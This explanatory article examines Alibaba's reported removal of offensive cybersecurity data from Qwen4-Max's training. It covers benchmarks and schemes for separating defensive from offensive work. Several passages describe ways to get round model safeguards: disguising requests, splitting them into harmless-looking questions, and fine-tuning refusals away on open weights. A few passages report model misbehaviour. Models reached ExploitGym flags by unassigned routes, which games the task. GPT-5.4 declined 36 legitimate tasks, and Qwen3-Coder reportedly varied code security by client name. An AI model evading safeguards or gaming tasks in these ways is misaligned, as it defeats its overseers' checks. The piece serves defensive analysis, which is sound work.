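# Qwen4-Max and the removal of offensive cybersecurity material from AI training data

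## What is Qwen4-Max, and how does a model acquire security skills?

Qwen4-Max is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text and code and then produces both. The Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company Alibaba released it on 16 November 2026 as the new flagship of its Qwen family. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), Alibaba said at launch that it had kept training data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and had removed data meant to improve attack skills. How much this removal can achieve depends on how a model acquires security skills and on who can get the finished model.

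### The launch and the weights

The Qwen family ranges from models small enough to run on a laptop to the Max tier, the largest and most capable. Model size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026), Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 71 billion of them to process a given token (a word or a piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, keeps a very large model affordable to run.

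Customers can use the model only through Alibaba's own services. Developers send requests to QwenCloud, and other users have the Qwen Studio, QwenWork and Qoder applications, as listed in TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Nobody outside the company can download the weights, the files that hold the parameters. A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and modify those files. One common modification is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset.

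Alibaba promised smaller Qwen4 models with open weights "soon" but gave no date, according to the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December. It has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and its licence lets anyone modify it and use it commercially, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It is roughly a seventieth the size of Qwen4-Max, whose weights remain closed.

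Only one earlier Max model had open weights, though some coverage treated Qwen4-Max's closed weights as a break with the past. The summary line of Stan's article, for instance, contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", as though those had all been open. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026), an article by DeepLearning.AI, an education company that also publishes AI news, Alibaba offered its Max models through its own services from the start of the line in January 2025 and released weights only for smaller models. It did the same with Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max. DeepLearning.AI's earlier article, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, dates the closed top models only from late 2025, presumably because it counts whichever Qwen model was strongest at the time, whether or not it was a Max model.

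The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, the direct predecessor of Qwen4-Max. Alibaba (2026) announced it on 3 August and said the weights would follow a week later. Quartz (2026) noted that the company had never before released the weights of a model that large. But the downloadable version handles only text, lacks the online version's full million-token context window, and carries a custom licence with extra conditions for large businesses.

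Max models usually have closed weights, so Qwen4-Max's closed weights are weak evidence that Alibaba has become more cautious about security. When Qwen3.7-Max stayed closed, DeepLearning.AI took it as a sign that Alibaba wanted to earn revenue from its best models. The same motive would explain Qwen4-Max's closed weights equally well.

### Security terms in one example

Suppose a phone app opens pictures. Every picture file begins with a few bytes that give its width and height, and the app sets aside enough memory for a picture of that size. But the programmer forgot to make the app check whether the picture data that follows fits in that memory.

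The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone could use to make the software do what its owner forbids. A researcher who suspects the flaw might build a picture with too much data in it, open it, and watch the app crash. That picture, which does nothing except crash the app, is a proof of concept, an input or short program that shows a vulnerability is real.

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. In this case, it is a picture whose surplus data is placed in memory so precisely that the app runs the attacker's instructions and copies the owner's private photos to a stranger. Turning the crash into a takeover usually takes far more skill than finding the crash. The patch, a code change that removes the vulnerability, may be two lines that compare the sizes and reject any picture that does not fit.

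Writing the patch and building the exploit require much the same knowledge, above all how the app lays out its memory and what happens when data runs past the end of its space. A great deal of security knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers.

### What a model learns in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect text and code from the web, books and software archives, clean it, and split it into tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Max, an early member of the Max line, on about 20 trillion tokens, according to *Primers • Alibaba Qwen 2.5*.

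The exercise itself is simple. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then compares this forecast with the token that really did come next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

penalty = −ln(p)

If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69. If it gave one per cent, the penalty is about 4.6. A calculation that runs backwards through the model finds how each parameter contributed to the penalty, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. It repeats this with new batches of text until the data or the budget runs out.

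A model picks up knowledge by learning to predict text, without anyone entering facts into it. It can better predict the next word of "the app crashed because it wrote past the end of the" if its parameters somehow capture what buffers are and why programs overrun them. Training builds up this knowledge because it lowers the penalty for wrong predictions, and spreads it across a vast number of parameters, mixed with everything else. There is no single entry for "attacks on picture files" that an engineer could later find and delete, so removing material before training is a different task from trying to suppress it afterwards.

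The model learns about security from several kinds of document. Textbooks and course notes explain how memory, networks and passwords work, and which classes of attack exploit their weaknesses. Vulnerability databases hold short, standard records of known flaws. The best known is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which numbers each publicly reported flaw and describes the affected product and the problem. A typical record doesn't include an attack, but it identifies the program, the version and the kind of input it mishandles.

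Source code can teach a model more about security than it may seem to, because of its change history. Programmers log every change to a program, with the lines before and after and usually a note on the reason. In the photo app's log, one entry would read something like "check picture size before copying", with the old code next to the new. The programmer only meant to fix the flaw, but the entry also shows exactly where it was. Attackers study new patches for that reason, hoping to reach users who haven't installed them yet. A model trained on millions of such entries learns from flaws paired with their repairs.

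Security researchers' write-ups are the closest thing on the public web to a manual for attack. A researcher who has found a flaw often publishes an account of how they found it, including what looked odd, which guesses failed, what caused the crash, and sometimes how to use the flaw to take control of the machine. Many write-ups include a proof of concept, and some include a complete exploit. Defenders read them to learn what to look for.

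This describes large language models in general, and we can only infer how far it applies to Qwen4-Max. DeepLearning.AI listed training data among the things Alibaba had not disclosed for both Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max. A model that writes and repairs code at the level Alibaba advertises has almost certainly trained on large amounts of source code, but we can't tell from the history of the Max line which databases or write-ups the training data included.

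### What post-training adds

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. If asked a question, it may reply with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model answers and acts. It usually begins with example conversations that contain good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers just as it learned to predict web pages. The model can also learn about security at this stage, for instance from examples in which an expert reviews code and points out a missing check.

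The model then goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Alibaba outlined its approach for Qwen3.7-Max, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives the main parts: a task, a harness (the software through which the model uses tools), and a verifier that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Alibaba trained the model on many combinations of these parts so that it would not learn tricks that work in only one setting. For Qwen3.8-Max, the tasks ranged from short ones to projects lasting several simulated or real days. The grading system ran the model's code, compared text and images with written criteria, and used other AI agents to inspect the results.

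These parts would need little change for a security exercise. In the photo app example, the task is to find a picture that crashes the app. The harness gives the model the source code and a way to run the app, and the verifier opens the model's picture and checks for a crash, with no human judge. If the task is to write a patch, the verifier applies it, opens the crashing picture again, and checks that ordinary photos still display. If the task is to write an exploit, the verifier can hide a secret string on the test machine and check whether the model reads it. Human security specialists have long practised on this last kind of puzzle, which they call a capture-the-flag exercise.

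This kind of practice strengthens a model's ability to persist and learn from failed attempts, which pretraining alone tends to leave weak. A model may have learned from pretraining that oversized data can crash a program, but still stop after one failed attempt. Reinforcement learning rewards it for trying a second malformed image, reading the error message, forming a guess about the memory layout and trying again. Much of the work of turning a known flaw into a working exploit consists of such steps.

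Neither of DeepLearning.AI's two articles mentions security exercises among Alibaba's training tasks, which centred on coding and office work. Ordinary coding practice is still relevant to security, because programmers routinely read unfamiliar code, run it and track down the cause of a failure, and people find vulnerabilities the same way.

### Three ways to limit a model

If someone asks a model for an image file that takes over the photo app and gets nothing useful back, an outside observer can't tell which of three possible causes is responsible.

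A model may never have learned how to carry out an attack. Developers can try to achieve this through data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the data before training. Clever prompts cannot extract knowledge the model does not have. However, a capable model can sometimes work out missing information from related material that was kept, and a user can also supply it in the prompt. Qwen4-Max accepts up to a million tokens in a single request, enough for several textbooks on attack methods. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders, because it removes dual-use knowledge along with the documents that contain it.

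A model may also have the knowledge but decline to give it because of refusal training, a part of post-training in which the model learns to turn down certain requests. The knowledge can remain in the parameters, so a user may still get it out by disguising the request, for example as a school exercise or a series of smaller, harmless-looking questions. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove the model's refusals, sometimes with fairly few examples.

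The third possibility is that a separate filter blocked the output. Many developers place a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, between the user and the model. It checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks anything in a forbidden category. The model may have written a working exploit that the user never received. A developer can easily update such a filter and relax it for vetted customers, such as a security firm, but the filter works only while requests pass through the developer's machines.

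Which limits last therefore depends on who holds the weights. Alibaba can use all three with Qwen4-Max, and it can add or tighten a filter without retraining the model. With a downloadable model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, whoever runs the copy decides whether to use a filter and can fine-tune the refusals away. Only a gap in what the model learned carries over to the downloaded copy. To close it, the new owner has to find the missing material and either give it to the model as input or train the model on it. This takes more work than switching off a filter, but a determined group could do it.

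## What exactly did Alibaba say it kept and removed?

The Qwen team announced the model in a post on its website, and Alibaba gave Reuters further test results. We know the wording of the claim about security data only from press reports, which typically gave it one sentence. Those sentences do not all mean the same thing.

In *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, written for the Korean developer community PyTorchKR, Park (2026) found that the launch post was mainly about efficiency and long professional tasks with specialist tools, rather than security.

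### How the press worded the claim

In Stan's version, Alibaba removed "data aimed at boosting attack skills". Read literally, this covers material that somebody made or chose to improve a model's ability to attack. A researcher who publishes an account of a flaw so that other defenders can learn from it has a different purpose, even if the account includes a working exploit.

According to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026), the company filtered "content related to offensive attacks". This is a much broader category, defined by subject matter, and it would include a textbook chapter on break-ins or a news story about a stolen database. Radar Digital also reports that Alibaba preserved knowledge for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities, but much writing about security would fit both descriptions.

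The two readings give different results for material about the photo app from the previous section. Alibaba's actual rules are unknown, so the sorting below is inferred from the two phrases.

| Material about the photo app | If Alibaba removed only data aimed at boosting attack skills | If Alibaba removed all content related to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry showing the patch | Stays | Stays |
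| Crashing picture, sent to the app's makers as a proof of concept | Stays | Could go either way |
| Public write-up that ends with a working exploit | Probably stays | Goes |
| Practice task that rewards a model for taking over the phone | Goes | Goes |

The French version falls between the two. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Alibaba lance Qwen4-Max, son nouveau modèle d'IA axé sur la performance* (2026), Alibaba set aside "certain" training data associated with offensive cyber activity. "Associated with" is broad, but "certain" implies that Alibaba kept some of that data.

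Two Spanish-language outlets described the intended effect of the filtering. According to the summary of a story by the Spanish agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026), Alibaba removed training data to limit cyberattacks and conserve defensive functions. The headline makes the stronger claim that the model prioritises cyberdefence, but a company that keeps its defensive data has not necessarily added any. The summary line of Maldonado (2026), *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-Max con 2,4 billones de parámetros*, goes further still and states that the filtering takes away offensive capabilities. Alibaba did remove data, but only tests of the finished model can show whether it lost an ability as a result.

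Reuters's report, at least as it appeared in Arabic, doesn't mention data removal. According to the version in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, *علي بابا تكشف عن نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي جديد مع تحسينات للسلامة* (2026), Alibaba strengthened safeguards to prevent misuse in areas such as cybercrime and hazardous materials. An almost identical article on 24.ae, *"علي بابا" تطلق نموذجاً جديداً للذكاء الاصطناعي مع تحسينات تعزز الأمان* (2026), uses "limit" instead of "prevent". Safeguards against misuse could mean data removal, but they could just as well mean refusal training or a classifier that blocks requests.

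Stan, Radar Digital and Le Monde Informatique agree that Alibaba removed some attack-related material from the training data and kept material on finding and fixing flaws. Any stronger claim depends on one journalist's wording.

### Safer code and the 14.7 per cent score

Several reports mention the data removal alongside a change in how Alibaba taught the model to program. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, training included security checks alongside the coding tests, which helped reduce flaws such as code injection, memory errors and weak access control. In code injection, a program runs something a user typed as if it were a command. The photo app's missing size check is a memory error. Access control is weak when, for instance, a customer can open a stranger's invoice by changing one digit in a web address.

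The reports don't explain how the checks worked. Given how Alibaba trained its earlier Max models, a likely design adds a second verifier to each coding task. One verifier runs the model's code to check that it works, and the other looks for known weaknesses. The model gets the full reward only if the code passes both. This kind of training changes how the model writes software without removing any knowledge, and a model that learns to avoid code injection probably also learns something about how it works.

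Alibaba gave one figure for code security. Radar Digital reports that, in results Alibaba disclosed to Reuters, Qwen4-Max scored 14.7 per cent on a test of secure code generation, compared with 8 per cent for its predecessor. Neither Arabic version of the Reuters story includes the score. Radar Digital does not name the test or explain what it counts, so the figure is hard to interpret.

If the score is the share of tasks for which the model wrote code that both works and is safe, successes almost doubled, from 8 to 14.7 in every hundred tasks, and failures fell by about 7 per cent, from 92 to 85.3. The model would still fail most of the test, though some of those failures might be programs that don't run. If the score measures only whether the code is free of known weaknesses, 14.7 per cent would be more worrying, because about 85 programs in a hundred would contain a security flaw.

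The number of tasks matters too, because a small test can produce a gap of this size by luck. If we treat the two results as separate samples of n tasks, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) is:

standard error = √[(0.147 × 0.853 + 0.08 × 0.92) / n]

With 100 tasks, this is about 4.5 percentage points, so a gain of 6.7 points could easily be partly luck. With 1,000 tasks, it is about 1.4 points, and luck would be a poor explanation for the same gain.

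The score measures the code a model writes when asked for ordinary software, so even a large and certain gain would be no evidence about its attack skills. Testers have to ask the model to attack something to measure those skills. A model that leaves the size check out of every photo app it writes could still, when asked, build a picture that takes over someone else's app. It's also possible for a model to include the check every time because it has learned exactly what an attacker would do without it.

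An older Qwen model offers some evidence that code safety can change while knowledge stays the same. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net, 2026) describes October findings from the company Hirundo. Hirundo reported that Qwen3-Coder writes more or less secure code depending on which client is named in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model in advance. Changing the client's name does not alter the model's parameters, so its knowledge of security flaws must be the same in each case. Hirundo has released a modified version of the model, which gives it an interest in finding a problem, and anoni.net had found no independent replication as of 1 November.

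### Weapons risks and internal tests

Alibaba also described measures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. For these it appears to have added training material, the opposite of what it did with cyber data. Radar Digital reports that the company strengthened protections with specific datasets and post-training adjustments. Stan calls this safety training. Neither account mentions removing CBRN material from the training data. If safety training here means refusal training, the model could still have the underlying knowledge.

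Accounts of Alibaba's claim about its own risk tests also differ. 24.ae reports that the tests found no evidence that the model has significant high-risk capabilities. Radar Digital reports that they found no evidence that the model could significantly expand users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. Radar Digital's wording describes uplift, meaning how much a model increases what a person can do compared with the tools they already have.

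A model can have a dangerous capability but give an attacker very little uplift. This would be true of Qwen4-Max if it could build the photo exploit and a model anyone can download could build it equally well. A company could truthfully report that it found no significant uplift from such a model, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model cannot attack.

A finding of "no evidence" deserves more weight if the testers looked hard. They might have asked each question once, or given the model tools and let it try for days. If they left its refusals on, they may have measured its willingness to help and learned little about its abilities. The reports don't give these details or specify which cyber tasks, if any, the tests included. Radar Digital notes that Reuters did not independently verify the results.

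Even if a thorough test found that Qwen4-Max had weak attack skills, it would not show that removing data had caused the weakness. The model might be worse than its rivals at the long, fiddly work that attacks require. Stan reports that in Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. A model that struggles with command-line work would probably struggle with many attacks too, whatever data its developer had removed.

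### What the reports leave out

Stan, Radar Digital and Le Monde Informatique each cover the removal in one sentence and omit most of what an engineer would need to judge it. The launch post may include some of the missing details.

Alibaba did not say whether it removed the material from pretraining or post-training data, which may be the most important omission. "Training data" can mean either. Stan's phrase fits post-training fairly well, because developers build practice tasks to improve a model's skills, while few people write web pages for that purpose. If Alibaba only dropped attack exercises from post-training, the model may still have been trained on thousands of exploit write-ups and just lack practice in using them. If it filtered the pretraining data, the gap in the model's knowledge could be much deeper, and the harm to defenders greater.

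None of the three gives Alibaba's definition of "offensive", so it is unclear whether Alibaba kept or removed proofs of concept or write-ups that contain both an exploit and its patch. It is also unclear whether it cut material that Qwen3.8-Max had trained on, which would be a real change between the two models, or left out newly collected material that no Qwen model had seen.

Alibaba also gave no figure for how much data it removed. Even a percentage would be hard to interpret, because the total is unknown. Park points out that Alibaba's chart of the pretraining run shows progress in per cent, not tokens. Qwen2.5-Max was trained on roughly 20 trillion tokens. Even 0.1 per cent of that would be 20 billion tokens, which could easily hold most of the detailed attack material on the public web.

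The sorting method is also unknown. Alibaba might have searched for keywords, dropped entire websites or run a classifier over every document, and each method produces different errors. A filter can miss attack material or discard harmless and defensive documents. Because attack material is rare, even a low rate of the second error can mean that most discarded documents should have stayed. In an invented example, if 1,000 of a million documents are offensive, a filter that catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest removes 950 offensive documents and 9,990 others, so about nine in ten of its removals are mistakes. Without the real error rates, we can't tell whether Alibaba kept its defensive data as fully as it intended.

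The reports also mention no comparison with an unfiltered model. The cleanest test would be to train two models the same way, one with the attack data and one without, and give both the same security tasks. A second training run at 2.4 trillion parameters would be extremely expensive, but a developer could run the test on smaller models. Comparing Qwen4-Max with Qwen3.8-Max is a poor substitute because any difference in attack skills could have several causes. According to Park, Alibaba redesigned three parts of the architecture between the two models.

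Alibaba could have run an easier check with a measurement it already used. It measured how well the model predicts text after pretraining alone, in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to predict one byte of text. This is closely related to the penalty that pretraining reduces, and lower is better. Park reports that Qwen4-Max improved on its predecessor by about 5 to 13 per cent in each of four areas: knowledge, code, question answering and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Security was not a separate area. If Alibaba had run the same measurement on exploit write-ups and on patches, and found that the model had become better at predicting patches but worse at predicting exploits, that would have been decent evidence that a pretraining filter had worked.

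It is also unclear whether the removal extends to the smaller Qwen4 models. According to Park, Alibaba promised in the launch post that they would share the flagship's lineage and its generation of training techniques. That might include the data filtering, or only the methods that made training more efficient. The answer matters more for these models than for Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba promised to release their weights openly and cannot put a filter in front of a downloaded copy.

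## Where does defensive security knowledge end and offensive knowledge begin?

To remove attack material from training data, a developer needs a rule for recognising it. The press reports on Qwen4-Max don't give Alibaba's rule, and there is no obvious line between defensive and offensive security work, because people who protect software and people who break into it do many of the same tasks in the same order.

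### The stages of security work

The work starts with finding a flaw. In the photo app, that means discovering that a picture can hold more data than the app has made room for. A person can find this by reading the code or by using a program that feeds the app huge numbers of random pictures, a method called fuzzing. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software since 2016. Attackers search in the same ways, hoping to find flaws before defenders do.

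Someone then has to confirm the suspected flaw, in this case by producing a picture that crashes the app. This can be slow even when somebody has already described the problem. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite a finding that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, and much longer if nobody has published a usable proof of concept.

The next step is to trace the cause. A program often crashes some distance from the mistake, so a programmer has to trace the crash back to the missing size check before fixing the bug. An attacker does the same tracing to learn which parts of memory the surplus data can reach.

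After finding a flaw, attackers and defenders mostly do different work. Defenders patch it, since an attacker gains nothing from a repaired app. Exploits are built mainly by attackers, but some defenders build them too. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, need working exploits, and a software maker may build one to learn how serious a flaw is.

Once an exploit has worked, the intruder can operate inside the network, starting from the one phone or server they control. They try to gain more privileges, reach other machines and stay unnoticed. Penetration testers also practise this. The much larger group of staff who watch for intrusions and clean up after them must recognise these moves but seldom have to perform them.

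Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, loosens restrictions for vetted security professionals through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives a rough idea of who needs which capabilities. Customers need no special access to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts. Individuals and organisations can apply for a tier that covers confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. A stricter tier covers exploit development and penetration testing, and is open only to organisations, normally with a limit of 75 people in each.

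### Five documents about one flaw

Suppose the photo app's flaw becomes public and five documents about it appear online. In an advisory, the app's makers list the affected versions and urge everyone to update. The researcher who found the flaw posts the crashing picture on the app's bug tracker. The makers release a patch with an automatic test, which opens that picture and checks that the repaired app rejects it. A penetration-testing firm publishes an exploit so its customers can check their own phones. A course for corporate security staff includes a guide to how an intruder could get from one phone to the company's file servers, so the staff know what to watch for.

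A developer could sort these documents in at least three ways. A purpose rule keeps documents written to help defenders. A stage rule keeps material from every stage up to and including the patch, and removes exploits and intrusion techniques. A document-type rule keeps prose and ordinary source code, but removes any file or program that triggers the flaw when opened or run.

| Document | Purpose rule | Stage rule | Document-type rule |
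|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Crashing picture | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Patch with its test | Keep | Keep | Keep the patch, remove the test |
| Exploit | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Guide to intruding further | Keep | Remove | Keep |

The rules agree completely only on the advisory.

The purpose rule removes nothing here, and it would probably remove little from the public web, because so much security writing has a defensive purpose or claims one. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) showed how little a stated purpose reveals. They asked three leading models twice to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and erase the logs, changing only the opening words. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. People have more reason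 to lie in a request than on a web page, but an attacker can use an exploit just as well when its defensive label is honest.

The stage rule comes closest to what Alibaba reportedly did, since it keeps the material on finding and fixing flaws. Applying it requires a person or program to judge how far each document goes toward an attack. Many write-ups start with an unexplained crash and end with a takeover of the system, so the developer must either split them or lose the defensive part.

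A document-type rule is much easier to apply, because a file's format or source website is often enough to classify it. But the rule removes the picture that causes a crash, which would help a model learn to confirm flaws, and keeps the intrusion guide because it is prose.

In practice, too, the test published with a patch can reveal an input that triggers the flaw. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) needed crashing inputs for flaws that Google's fuzzers had found in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Google keeps those inputs private, but the researchers recovered them from the tests published with the patches.

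### What a patch gives away

Wang, Shi and colleagues note that attackers routinely study patches to learn where a flaw was. The test published with a patch may also show them how to trigger the flaw.

The October 2026 emergency over PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, shows how hard this is to avoid. Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Their severity rating was 9.2 out of 10 (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). OpenAI said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

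*PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that in early August the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to work out how an attacker could seize control of a PHP server. A small group then kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix, which changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

News of the flaws leaked just before the planned release. On 20 October their CVE numbers appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its working exploit. The next morning the software supplier Chainguard released ready-built software containing the fix, which a skilled reader could in principle have compared with an older copy to see what had changed. The PHP project issued its patches later that day.

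*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, days before the patches, and reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. That surge would be expected if attackers learned from the patches, but the leaked details were circulating at the same time, so the timing can't show how much the patches contributed. The attempts on 17 October can't have relied on the patches, which had not yet been published.

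The damage is harder to establish. Many websites went offline as a precaution, but *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly notes that this is not evidence that anyone had hacked them. According to Alspach, the security firm WatchTowr reported on 21 October that attackers were trying to use both flaws, but it did not establish how many organisations they had compromised. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction.

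The patch had to be released to protect websites, even though attackers could learn from it where to look. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reactions, including one from a PHP core developer who insisted that patching was the only remedy.

The flaw's earlier history poses an even harder problem for anyone designing a filter. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, engineer Mihail Kirov recalls auditing PHP's core in 2024 and reporting two problems in the same part of the code. The audit filed one as a crash, and two years later three teams independently turned it into a working attack within six weeks. Tolmo sells security-testing software and has an interest in alarming its readers, but Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the bug.

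A stage rule would have kept the 2024 report as an ordinary record of a crash. The code didn't change between 2024 and 2026, but researchers got better at turning such a crash into an attack, partly because AI helped them. How dangerous a document is therefore depends on the reader's skill, which a filter can't determine from the document.

### What CyberGym and ExploitGym measure

Developers often report a model's security skills as a benchmark score, but not every such score measures attack skill. Two widely used benchmarks with similar names measure different stages of security work.

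CyberGym contains 1,507 real flaws, all since patched, from 188 software projects. In the main task, the model receives the unpatched source code and a short description of one flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The model can submit an input, see the result and try again.

The scoring program runs the final input on the software from before and after the patch. Both versions contain sanitizers, which are added checks that crash a program when it misuses memory. The model succeeds if the old version crashes and the patched one doesn't. For the photo app, a picture that crashes the app for an unrelated reason doesn't count, because it would crash the patched app too. The score is the percentage of flaws the model reproduces.

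The researchers can also change how much help the model gets. In the hardest setting, it receives no description and must find a flaw by itself. In the easiest, it receives the patch, like an attacker who studies a published fix.

A CyberGym score therefore mainly measures how well a model confirms flaws. A follow-up, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers more of the sequence by requiring the model to find, trigger and patch 920 vulnerabilities. It ends with the patch and doesn't require the model to take control of anything.

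ExploitGym gives the model source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers the flaw and causes a crash. The model must turn that input into a working exploit, by default without seeing the patch. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, many of them from CyberGym's collection. The rest involve Chrome's JavaScript engine or the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. ExploitGym had to rebuild the ordinary programs without sanitizers, which stop a program at the first memory error and so leave an attacker nothing to take over.

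Each target machine holds a secret string that the model can read only by running code with rights it shouldn't have. To score, the model must capture the string, and an AI judge must confirm from the record of the attempt that it used the flaw it was given. Claude Mythos Preview captured the string by another route in 69 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Often the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. Sometimes it abandoned the assigned flaw as a dead end and searched for a new one, so even a test of exploitation draws on the skill of finding flaws.

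Low ExploitGym scores can have causes other than a lack of skill. Some tasks have no known solution, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. In the main tests, each model had one attempt of up to two hours. Refusals also count as failures, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds.

If Alibaba used something like the stage rule to keep defensive knowledge and remove offensive knowledge, Qwen4-Max should do relatively well on CyberGym and badly on ExploitGym. We couldn't learn much from either score alone.

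### Published attempts to draw the line

Security specialists have standard catalogues of attack and defence. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a list of techniques that attackers use, and D3FEND, a list of countermeasures. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into successive stages. A developer might try to remove whatever matches ATT&CK and keep whatever matches D3FEND.

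Linder and colleagues explain that this would go wrong because many ATT&CK techniques are also routine administration. They compare two requests for help making software start automatically, one on Windows computers and the other on a type of Cisco network device. Both requests fall into the same category in ATT&CK and the Kill Chain. But Windows administrators do this routinely, while the Cisco request is less common, takes more expertise and involves equipment on which intruders are harder to detect.

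Their own framework rates a request on five scales: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it supplies, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. On the first scale, checking a company's code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, checking it for common security flaws contributes minimally, and writing exploits for those flaws contributes meaningfully. Finding live targets and attacking them completes or nearly completes the attack. Each developer decides where to set limits on these scales. The ratings rely on the judgement of experts, who sometimes disagree.

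The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the skills that developers test for, such as gathering information about a target, writing malicious code and operating inside networks. The list includes "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" as a single item, while Alibaba describes a boundary between the two. The members' risk thresholds don't draw that boundary either, since they mostly concern results, such as whether a model could enable novices to carry out sophisticated attacks or could complete an attack without human help.

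Anthropic has published something closer to a line, in its description of the classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5. It sorts cyber activities into four classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, evading security software, carrying off stolen data |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, moving through a network, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find |
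| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works |

Under this scheme, work on the photo app's patch is benign and work on its exploit is high-risk. The picture that crashes the app has no obvious place in it, because Anthropic doesn't list proofs of concept separately.

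Finding flaws appears in two classes, and the boundary between them moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A model that could find it then would have given attackers a great advantage, but today it would give them none because every security scanner detects the flaw. A developer can adjust a classifier when the boundary moves, but cannot easily put discarded material back into a model that has finished training.

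All of these schemes classify actions, requests or skills, and none was designed to classify training documents. This matters most for high-risk dual use, where Anthropic holds that legitimate and harmful work are separated by context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. A developer can relax a classifier for verified customers, but filtering the training data withholds the same material from every user, whether a penetration tester or a criminal.

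### Can defenders do without exploits?

Many defenders argue that they must understand attacks to test their own systems. The ExploitGym paper by Wang and colleagues says that exploits show defenders how severe a flaw is, which patches are most urgent, and whether other protections work. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of imitating attacks on water treatment plants to protect them.

The PHP case supports this view. If someone had written a working exploit in 2024, the defect would probably have looked urgent and might have been repaired two years before attackers tried to use it.

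The opposing view is that developers can withhold full exploits and intrusion practice with little harm to defense, because most defensive work is finished before either is needed. Programmers can write the photo app's patch once they understand the crash, and they can often check it without an exploit. During the CyberGym tests, crashing inputs alone exposed 17 incomplete patches and 10 previously unknown flaws. Anthropic also argues that attackers gain far more than defenders from what it puts in its prohibited class.

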